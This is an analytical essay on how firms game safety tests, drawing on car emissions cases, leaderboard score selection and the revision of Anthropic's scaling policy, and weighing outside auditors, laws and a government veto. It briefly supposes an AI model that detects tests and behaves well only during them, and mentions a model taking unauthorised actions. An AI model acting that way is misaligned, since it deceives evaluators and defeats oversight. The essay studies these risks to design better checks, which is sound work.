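Graded measures can still leave plenty of room for gaming, as European carmakers showed. After 2007, the EU limited the average carbon emissions of all the cars a company sold and fined companies that exceeded the limit. This gave carmakers a reason to lower the test result of every car, not only those near a cutoff, although some countries' car taxes also had cutoffs. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) compared official fuel ratings with fuel purchases by more than 250,000 drivers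 in the Netherlands. The gap between official and actual fuel consumption was small and fairly stable for cars made before 2007. For 2014 models it averaged more than 50%, and about 65% of the improvement recorded in tests since the policy began was false.

According to media and industry accounts, carmakers taped over seams, removed side mirrors and overinflated tyres for the tests. They could improve their results this way without improving the car on the road. The carmakers also funded the nominally independent testing firms. In the simple model, a graded consequence shifts each score by a single point only because the model assumes that larger shifts quickly become difficult, whereas loose rules had made them easy in the car tests.

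Volkswagen sold about 590,000 vehicles in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, that passed emissions tests without meeting the standard on the road. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* describes software that detected an emissions test and turned the full emissions controls on only during the test. In normal driving, the vehicles emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen later agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims.

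The Volkswagen case shows that a system can pass a precise test for years while far exceeding the limit the test is meant to enforce. An AI model that recognised tests and behaved well only during them would create the same problem. Volkswagen designed its software to do this, but an AI model might learn to do it without its developers intending it.

### Selective scores in AI

In the best-documented AI example, companies wanted high scores rather than scores under a line. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and its rankings get a lot of press coverage. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked best. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released its Llama 4 models in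 April 2025.

Singh and colleagues measured the advantage by submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. That difference is due to chance, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If those margins are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. When they submitted two different versions of a larger model, the versions scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them.

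This is strong evidence that companies could choose among scores and that doing so helps them. It is weaker evidence of how much Meta gained, because the researchers never saw the scores of its private versions. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with Meta on the same leaderboard.

The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. But he had also said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, and he was leaving on bad terms with the AI division's new leadership.

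Neither case involved a safety gate. To pass one by selecting scores, a developer would report the lowest score instead of the highest, and the arithmetic would be the same. But people who run safety tests may have quite different motives from people trying to top a leaderboard. These cases show that AI companies sometimes select which scores to report, but they aren't evidence that any company has done so to pass a safety test.

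Williams and Freund describe how version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped the lower of the policy's two AI research thresholds, for automating an entry-level researcher's work, along with the safety case that went with it. That same month, Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out that Opus 4.6 had reached this threshold.

The timing looks bad but is weak evidence of evasion. Karnofsky had begun pushing for the rewrite a year earlier, and Anthropic published a report on Opus 4.6's potential for sabotage anyway. Still, the company escaped a requirement just as it was about to apply, without distorting any measurements. Outsiders could see the change because Anthropic published both versions, but they couldn't see it if a company quietly weakened its prompts.

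Outsiders can't check whether AI test results bunch just past a cutoff, as economists did with cars, because there are too few AI models. Sallee and Slemrod had 249 car models right beside a cutoff. If ten AI models scored close to a cutoff and six passed, that wouldn't be good evidence that companies had aimed for it, since six or more would pass by chance 38% of the time. To find out, an investigator would need the company's records of how it ran each test.

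### Karnofsky's case for removing the consequence

Karnofsky gives a first-hand account of the incentive inside Anthropic. The company's leadership saw a reasonable chance of reaching the old policy's next thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to have the required safeguards ready by then without a pause or something close to one.

Karnofsky then argues that a pause would have greatly damaged Anthropic and done the public little good, because the evidence of danger was still so ambiguous. Everyone involved in the assessments knew this, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He does not think the company made unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure before it got worse.

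He concludes that people can assess risk more honestly if the answer doesn't set off a drastic consequence. A Risk Report only has to describe the level of risk, whatever it is, whereas the old policy required Anthropic to show that it had met a particular standard.

Karnofsky's account of the pressure is credible. He worked on the policy and had little to gain by admitting that its assessments were under strain, although he also led the rewrite and has an interest in defending it. His account fits the simple model, in which a larger consequence makes larger distortions worthwhile. It is also supported by his more favourable account of the earlier safeguards against known weapons. He believes the old policy pushed Anthropic to make its models much harder to jailbreak than it otherwise would have. That goal was ambitious but achievable, so the company could respond to the rule by strengthening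 its safeguards.

The claim that a pause would do the public little good is more open to dispute, and the case for binding commitments depends partly on rejecting it. But someone can accept Karnofsky's account of how the pressure arose without accepting his remedy. The pressure arose because the same company judged whether it had crossed the line and bore the consequences if it had. Anthropic reduced the consequences, but it could instead have kept them and let someone else make the judgement.

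Removing the consequence of a high grade also doesn't remove every reason to understate risk. A grade of "high" could still alarm customers, investors and regulators. Williams and Freund, who on balance prefer the new policy, point out that it still relies largely on self-reporting. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

They also identify an incentive in the old policy's escape clause, which let Anthropic relax its safeguards if rivals did not have equivalent ones. If the company had paused as promised and then used the clause, it would have had a reason to argue that its models added little risk, even if they added a lot. Any company that may justify a release by its marginal risk has the same incentive. Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must give approval in such cases, which is a useful check but not an external one.

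Anthropic's record since the change is mixed. In its August report it raised two of its risk grades and disclosed embarrassing failures, as Karnofsky's argument would predict. But it also told the public in that report that research acceleration was below 2, and METR found that the figure was 1.97 by one of the company's own indicators. It is also unclear whether the new policy caused the candour, because Anthropic had acted cautiously under the old one in its decision on Opus 4.

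### Making a false pass harder

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested the effect of changing the terms on which auditors work while keeping the same pass/fail line. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Some audits cost less than the measurements would have, which suggests that auditors did not always take them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that auditors systematically reported pollution just below the legal standard and that 29% of their readings falsely showed compliance. For particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, when the true figure was 59%.

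The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly chose half the plants in each region, assigned auditors to them at random, and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. An independent agency repeated a random 20% of each auditor's readings without warning, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people. The plants, especially the dirtiest ones, also cut their pollution.

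Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so their experiment can't show which part mattered most. Gujarat is also an imperfect comparison, because its regulator could fine or close a factory and a second team could measure the same chimney. An AI evaluator has no such legal power and often no agreed quantity to measure. Even so, the result weakens the argument that a company must remove the consequences attached to an assessment to keep it honest.

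Current reviews of AI companies have few of these protections. METR took no payment for its October assessment, but Anthropic chose the reviewer and controlled its access. A company can also decline to invite a critical reviewer back. In a system closer to Gujarat's, developers would pay into a common fund, and a separate body would assign an evaluator to each model. That body would need access to unreleased models and enough qualified evaluators to choose from.

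Random rechecks could deter false results without covering every model. In the simple model, suppose an outsider rechecks one result in five and always detects a false one. If the penalty for being caught is 40 units, the expected penalty is 8, equal to the loss from crossing the line honestly. Even the smallest false shift would then lose the company more than it saved. A recheck would not penalise a company that had really made its model safer, because the second result would agree with the first.

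Keeping test questions secret makes it harder to train a model to answer them. This advantage ends once the developer has seen the questions, so evaluators need a steady supply of new tasks and ideally a way to run them without showing them to the developer. Secrecy also makes it difficult for others to tell whether a test is any good. And a model may still detect that it is being tested without having seen the questions, much as Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests. A week after it accused Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would add screening for such software to its compliance checks. AI evaluators need to check models for similar behaviour, for example by comparing how a model behaves in tests with how it behaves in ordinary use.

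Fixing the test protocol before anyone sees a score closes off other ways to land just under the line. The protocol can specify the tools, the number of attempts and how to combine repeated runs. Singh and colleagues propose that Chatbot Arena publish every score permanently and limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. For a safety test, a complete log of results would prevent a developer from reporting only its lowest one.

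A protocol can become too predictable. European carmakers could tune an engine for the exact sequence of speeds in the official test, and Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance partly because such tests could miss new risks. It is better to keep the rules for counting and reporting fixed while changing the tasks. The protocol should also set only a minimum for elicitation, so that if an outside team gets a higher score with better prompts, the decision takes that score into account.

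Graduated consequences reduce what a company gains by landing just under a line. A developer might add monitoring at 50 tasks, restrict access to some users at 55 and require stronger safeguards at 60. Each step would burden the company less than a pause, so the company would have less reason to avoid it. But Europe's fuel tests show that companies will skew graded results heavily when it is easy to do so, so smaller steps still need outside checks. Some results might also justify a pause, and adding earlier steps would not make a pause much less of a burden. The case for an outside evaluator is strongest for that decision, because the company has the most to gain from a favourable result.

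## What a binding line adds, and whether companies can bind themselves

An outside evaluator can report that a model has crossed a line, but the company still has to act on the report. The first safety policies were meant to settle the company's response in advance. A company that promises to hold back any model with a certain ability is making a precommitment, which means limiting its later choices because it expects to be tempted to release one anyway.

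Supporters of such promises expect three benefits. People who choose a line before they know the score will find it harder to talk themselves into a release. Outsiders can compare the promise with what the company does. And staff who know that a missing safeguard will delay the next model have a reason to build it in time.

The effect of a binding line depends on how hard it is for the company to withdraw its promise. Anthropic's board can change the company's policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company only has to publish the new version by the day it takes effect. A company with that much freedom will probably keep a promise only while keeping it hurts the company less than breaking it would. Suppose breaking it would hurt the company by 10 units through lost trust, resignations and bad press. The company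 will install safeguards that hurt it by 4 units, but it will rewrite the promise if the promise requires a pause that would hurt it by 50.

A promise to delay a release until safeguards are ready can get those safeguards built even when people doubt that the company would keep the promise. Suppose the next model has a 50% chance of crossing the line, the delay would cost 40 units, and preparing the safeguards now costs 4. The expected cost of being unprepared is 20 units, so the company should prepare. If staff think there is a 70% chance that executives would drop the rule rather than accept the delay, the expected cost falls to 6, and preparing is still worthwhile. It stops being worthwhile only when that chance is above 80%. But if the safeguards cost 100 units, the company won't build them even if everyone is certain the rule will hold.

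### What the old rule got done

The jailbreak resistance that Karnofsky credits to the old policy fits this pattern. It required work from people across the company. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the live product and keep them fast and cheap. Other staff had to handle complaints about false alarms and decide which customers deserved exemptions. The partners that sell Claude on their own platforms had to apply the same rules. Many of these people had other priorities and their own views about what was dangerous.

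The policy helped mainly by making it common knowledge that the company's leaders had publicly adopted the goal. Anyone whose decision endangered it could expect an argument. Karnofsky thinks this did more than the threat of a pause. He also found that publishing an account of the safeguards discouraged people from weakening them, because someone would have to explain the change in the next update. He is unsure whether jailbreak resistance on these few topics was worth the effort.

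The results for security were more mixed. The rule led Anthropic to expand its security work, but also to concentrate on a few prominent measures, especially limits on how fast data could leave its systems. Karnofsky worries that this took effort away from less glamorous work that would have protected against more kinds of attack. Staff also disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it required Anthropic to stop skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the model's weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it didn't cover such employees, in which case Anthropic would probably have met it without the data limits. If a company's own staff disagree this much about what a rule requires, outsiders have little chance of spotting a breach.

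The higher levels gave even less guidance. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic never clearly defined the next set of standards. People inside the company generally took them to require protecting the weights from state-backed attackers. RAND, whose security levels Anthropic refers to, has concluded that its top level is not currently possible. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic could either try measures that were unlikely to work and would probably waste a lot of effort, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement wouldn't apply soon.

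He concludes that a forcing function, a rule that makes people do work they would otherwise put off, needs a target that is ambitious but achievable. A runner will finish faster by trying for a personal best than for a world record. This is convincing advice on getting work done, but a list of achievable goals doesn't cover the case in which no achievable safeguard is good enough. The old policy was supposed to cover that case too, by having the company wait.

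### What version 3.0 removed

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its escalating tiers of safeguards and the implied promise to pause. The old policy specified safeguards for two levels of capability beyond current models, while the new one covers only the next level. Anthropic also replaced its promise to protect against theft by states with a recommendation to the whole industry.

Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. It still promises to keep its existing protections against known chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. But Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy, along with cyberattacks, which the old version had listed for further assessment. Less than two months later, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, and had to do so outside the policy.

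Besides the Risk Reports, the main replacement is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls these goals "not hard commitments" and plans to publicly grade its progress. The company will try not to weaken a goal merely because it missed that goal. About once a year, an outside party checks whether the company has followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

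Williams and Freund point out that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it could not keep the promises that remain firm. They suggest additions such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals and board approval before the company releases a model above a certain capability. Outsiders could check both fairly easily, and both are undemanding enough that a company would probably keep them under pressure.

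### Whether there was a promise to break

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the old policy was a firm commitment and that he should hold the company to it. He makes an exception for Karnofsky, who had consistently described it in looser terms. Habryka argues that a company hasn't committed to pausing under a certain condition if it can change the condition whenever it likes, so a pause ultimately depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea.

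Karnofsky answers that the policy was always open to revision, that it contained an escape clause, and that he never expected revisions to be limited to details. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but says he has seen few specific accounts of who relied on which promise.

Habryka's account is specific, and Williams and Freund also think Anthropic gave many people this impression and failed to correct it. The critics are right on this point. A company doesn't warn readers that it may drop a policy's central promise just by reserving the right to revise the policy, especially when its own employees are telling them to rely on that promise.

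Mowshowitz goes further in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on and made it harder for AI companies and governments to trust each other later. He credits Anthropic for admitting the change before the company reached the line. But he now regards everything in the policy as a statement of intent, and objects to Anthropic's continued use of the word "committed".

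Karnofsky was frustrated that people treated any loosening of the policy as dishonourable. Mowshowitz replies that this reaction was the enforcement mechanism. No court enforces a voluntary promise, so public anger is the main deterrent to breaking it. If people had not objected, the next company to drop a promise would have had even less to fear.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but later changed their minds. As they see it, Anthropic had three choices if it could not build the required safeguards. It could pause and fall behind, invoke its escape clause and argue that it was adding little risk, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third because it is honest. They already doubted that the company would pause, so they thought little was lost by dropping the promise.

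They still acknowledge some losses from giving up the commitment to pause. A pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and might have prompted governments to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies a release would have much less effect. Other companies might also copy the retreat but not the new reports. Their three choices leave out a smaller automatic consequence that Anthropic could have honestly promised, such as restricting a model to vetted customers until its safeguards are ready.

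### Would pausing alone make anyone safer?

Anthropic's main defence is that the risk to society depends on every developer. It argues that if one company pauses development to build safeguards while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will determine how fast AI advances, and the careful company will lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic acknowledged in February that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

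A reader's comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) illustrates the argument with hypothetical numbers. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly, but only 60% if a rival does. If Anthropic alone stopped, the chance of disaster would then double from 20% to 40%.

That leaves out the possibility that a pause would persuade others. Suppose it has a probability *x* of leading to a general slowdown that cuts the chance of disaster to 5%. Pausing is the better choice if

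0.05*x* + 0.40(1 − *x*) < 0.20, which means *x* > 57%

If the rivals are only slightly more dangerous, with a 25% chance of disaster instead of 40%, pausing is better whenever *x* is above 25%. The argument therefore depends on how much safer Anthropic is than its rivals and on how others would react to a pause. Anthropic has a clear interest in believing it is much safer. Karnofsky is more convincing when he doubts that anyone can be persuaded while the evidence is still ambiguous, but a company can test this only by pausing.

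Quartz (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic set out two conditions for a credible slowdown. Several well-resourced developers in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to verify that the others had stopped. Verification is hard because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. Any developer that secretly continued could take the lead.

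An earlier proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, was meant to remove the disadvantage of stopping first. When one developer's model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, that developer pauses certain work and the others, once notified, pause related work too. They resume when they have put precautions in place and met safety thresholds. In the simplest version, only public pressure pushes developers to comply, so it has the same weakness as the promise Anthropic withdrew.

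OpenAI also argued, in a report quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that no single lab should decide the pace of AI development and that democratic governments must determine the rules.

### When rivals do not follow

Anthropic and OpenAI have both written rules for what happens when a competitor is less careful. Anthropic has changed its version twice.

| Policy | Situation | What the company may or must do |
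|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe | May loosen its own restrictions |
| Anthropic, 2024 to 2025 | A rival passes, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards | May lower its own safeguards, but must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all relevant rivals can show that they have contained the risk | Must delay until its own safeguards are strong enough |
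| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards | May adjust its own requirements, subject to conditions |

Anthropic's policy used to require strict safeguards by default, though the company could relax them if rivals fell short. The current policy starts from weaker safeguards, and the company adopts stronger ones if it is well ahead or its rivals are equally careful. Mowshowitz emphasises that Anthropic can now reach the threshold before its rivals, whereas the old clause applied once a rival was already at or near it, when Anthropic could argue that it would add little risk.

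Although Anthropic has now met its threshold for AI research, the promise to delay probably has little force at present because the evidence about rivals that would trigger a delay is very hard to get.

A third clause is easier to trigger. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a rival uses a much better safeguard, and Anthropic could adopt that safeguard at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay anything in the meantime. Williams and Freund welcome this clause and hope other companies will copy it.

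The clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has stricter conditions. The company must rigorously confirm that the rival has acted, judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and admit publicly that it is relaxing them. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, so the minimum it must maintain depends on the rival. If the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still meet this condition.

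### What the law requires

A law could solve part of this problem, since it applies to competitors too and a company can't repeal it. The companies' policies have already served as a model for rules in California, New York and the European Union.

| Rule | Thresholds or tiers | Safety margin | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer describes its own thresholds, which may have several tiers | Not required | No |
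| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Much as in California | Not required | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Measurable tiers based on capability, including at least one the model has not reached | Required | Yes, if the developer judges the risk unacceptable; the European Commission has separate powers |

SB 53 applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with over 10²⁶ operations. Each must publish a framework describing how it identifies dangerous capabilities and reduces the risk, and failing to follow that framework violates the law. But the company writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes any important change and the reasons for it within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company in this group and would not deter one facing a long delay.

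Anthropic also has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for meeting its statutory duties, so SB 53 does not automatically make everything in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy enforceable.

New York came closer to adopting a gate, because the legislature's original bill would have prohibited a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The legislature and the governor then agreed on amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the act close to California's law. The act takes effect in January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

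The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must define risk tiers for each systemic risk, or justify other criteria where tiers don't suit it. They must also leave a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation, later improvements to the model and safeguard failures. They may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market.

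Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed the Code. Anthropic therefore still has a commitment under European rules to hold back, although it removed that promise from its own policy. The company still chooses its tiers and decides whether the risk is acceptable, so the Code doesn't supply an independent line, but it gives a regulator grounds to ask how the company reached its decision. Under the AI Act, the Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher, for refusing. Companies don't need the Commission's approval before a release, so this power is more useful for stopping a model already on sale.

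The US government has relied on developers to give it access to their models voluntarily. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) describes an arrangement in which developers can let the federal government examine models above a threshold for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. An earlier proposal would have allowed 90 days. Officials who found a problem could warn the company, but because the programme is voluntary, they would have no power to delay or block the release.

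Karnofsky has observed that lawmakers find it much easier to require what companies already do. He concludes that companies should adopt more practices that don't slow them down, which laws can then require of everyone. Mowshowitz draws the opposite lesson, that if laws follow practice, a company that drops its promise to pause makes it less likely that any law will require a pause. Both could be right, in which case the law will gradually require more reports and tests while leaving the hardest decision, whether to pause, to the companies.

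### A government veto

Amodei wants lawmakers to go further. In June 2026, he called transparency laws, chip export controls and similar measures "not enough", though they had been all that seemed possible. His November essay proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, employee-like access for evaluators, a limit on using new models to build their successors, and government power to slow the leading developers.

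The government could block public releases and internal training or use if they posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Amodei considered two ways to slow development, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). The government could limit the computing power companies use for AI research, or it could stop them from training or deploying a model without matching safeguards. He is open to both but prefers the second because it rewards companies for making their models safer. He suggests that a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, could decide when a pause is warranted.

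Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes him as proposing to block models that reach "certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security". His proposal closely resembles the rule Anthropic dropped nine months earlier, except that the government would apply it to other companies too. The two positions are consistent because a company that objects to pausing alone can support a pause that also binds its American rivals, although the rule would not bind Chinese ones.

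Amodei wants the veto to follow a well-defined administrative process, to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, supports the veto. But he argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that contested judgements are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so weak. He would still rather have the government make those judgements than trust companies to weigh the public's interests against their own.

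Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Inspectors could measure compute more easily than they could judge a safety argument. Compute is a poor guide to whether a particular model is dangerous, but it is much more closely related to the pace of progress across the industry, which the cap is meant to slow.

Amodei's limit on self-improvement is simpler to apply than the veto. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and an agency could extend the period. Lifland estimates from his modelling that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five. These are the middle results of very wide ranges, and he generously assumes the wait applies to every small improvement. Lifland welcomes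 the idea but considers the period too short. He thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, far longer than the US lead over China, so a domestic law could not provide enough time without an international agreement.

The opposite worry is about government power. The Internet Governance Project warns that requiring national security review of information technology before its release should not be taken lightly. It was writing about the voluntary programme, and the concern is stronger for a compulsory one. An agency that can block a model for safety reasons could also use that power to favour certain companies or to keep a useful model for itself. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce this risk, but they would also slow the process and require the government to define in advance what counts as unacceptable, which the companies have found difficult.

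Amodei would also let states pass stricter laws in most areas and keep companies liable for harm from their carelessness, even if they comply with the new law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both points. He is less convinced that careful work can make the risks very small, as Amodei believes. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate for superintelligence.

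### The pause of November 30

In the same essay, published on November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. Some news reports confused this pause with the six-week training delay, but the essay describes three separate measures.

| What Anthropic held back | Stated reason | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Misuse classifiers below the standard that more capable models require | When the classifiers are good enough; no date given |
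| Full internal use of one frontier model | More testing, and stronger monitoring and controls | No date given |
| Pretraining of the next model | Better security for its weights and better alignment | January at the earliest |

The release pause has already delayed some launches. As Amodei described it, the pause applies only to the general release of new models. Customers can therefore keep using existing Claude models, and he did not rule out giving a new one to selected partners.

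Anthropic paused the release in November because of its own assessment of its classifiers, when a delay could still prevent misuse. An earlier pause in training, by contrast, lasted several weeks and followed two incidents reported in late July, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). In one of those incidents, Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions.

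The pause seems to have resulted from a judgement rather than a binding rule. The Responsible Scaling Policy requires Anthropic to keep its protections against known chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as before, and weak classifiers on a new model might have broken that rule, but Amodei did not cite it. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", without stating the standard or which kinds of misuse it covers.

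The decision resembles the old if-then rules, since Anthropic will not release the models until the safeguards are ready. That is some evidence for Karnofsky's view that a company can act cautiously without binding itself. It is weaker evidence that the company would do so when the delay might last for years, the case he considered unreasonable.

It is also unclear how much Anthropic sacrificed by accepting the delays. Its shares rose by about 7% after the announcement, as Nolan reports, so investors evidently did not expect serious damage. The company has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders from the teams that build its models. This may be a larger sacrifice than the training delay. Lifland estimates from a model that delaying pretraining by six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or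 three days, because other research continues. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

In the spring, Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly he had been wrong about Anthropic if it ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. By Lifland's estimate, the six-week training delay would hardly meet those conditions.

Outsiders also can't tell how much the training delay differs from what Anthropic would have done anyway. One reader of StanislavKrym's post suggested that the company might just have finished pretraining one group of models and planned to use its computers for the later stages of training. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a pause that was only for show. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic could check this more reliably if the company showed them its training plans from before the decision.

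The release pause would be easier to check. Anthropic could publish now how well the classifiers must perform and let an evaluator test them before the models go on sale. That would turn its judgement into a pass/fail gate for this release without committing the company to one for later releases.
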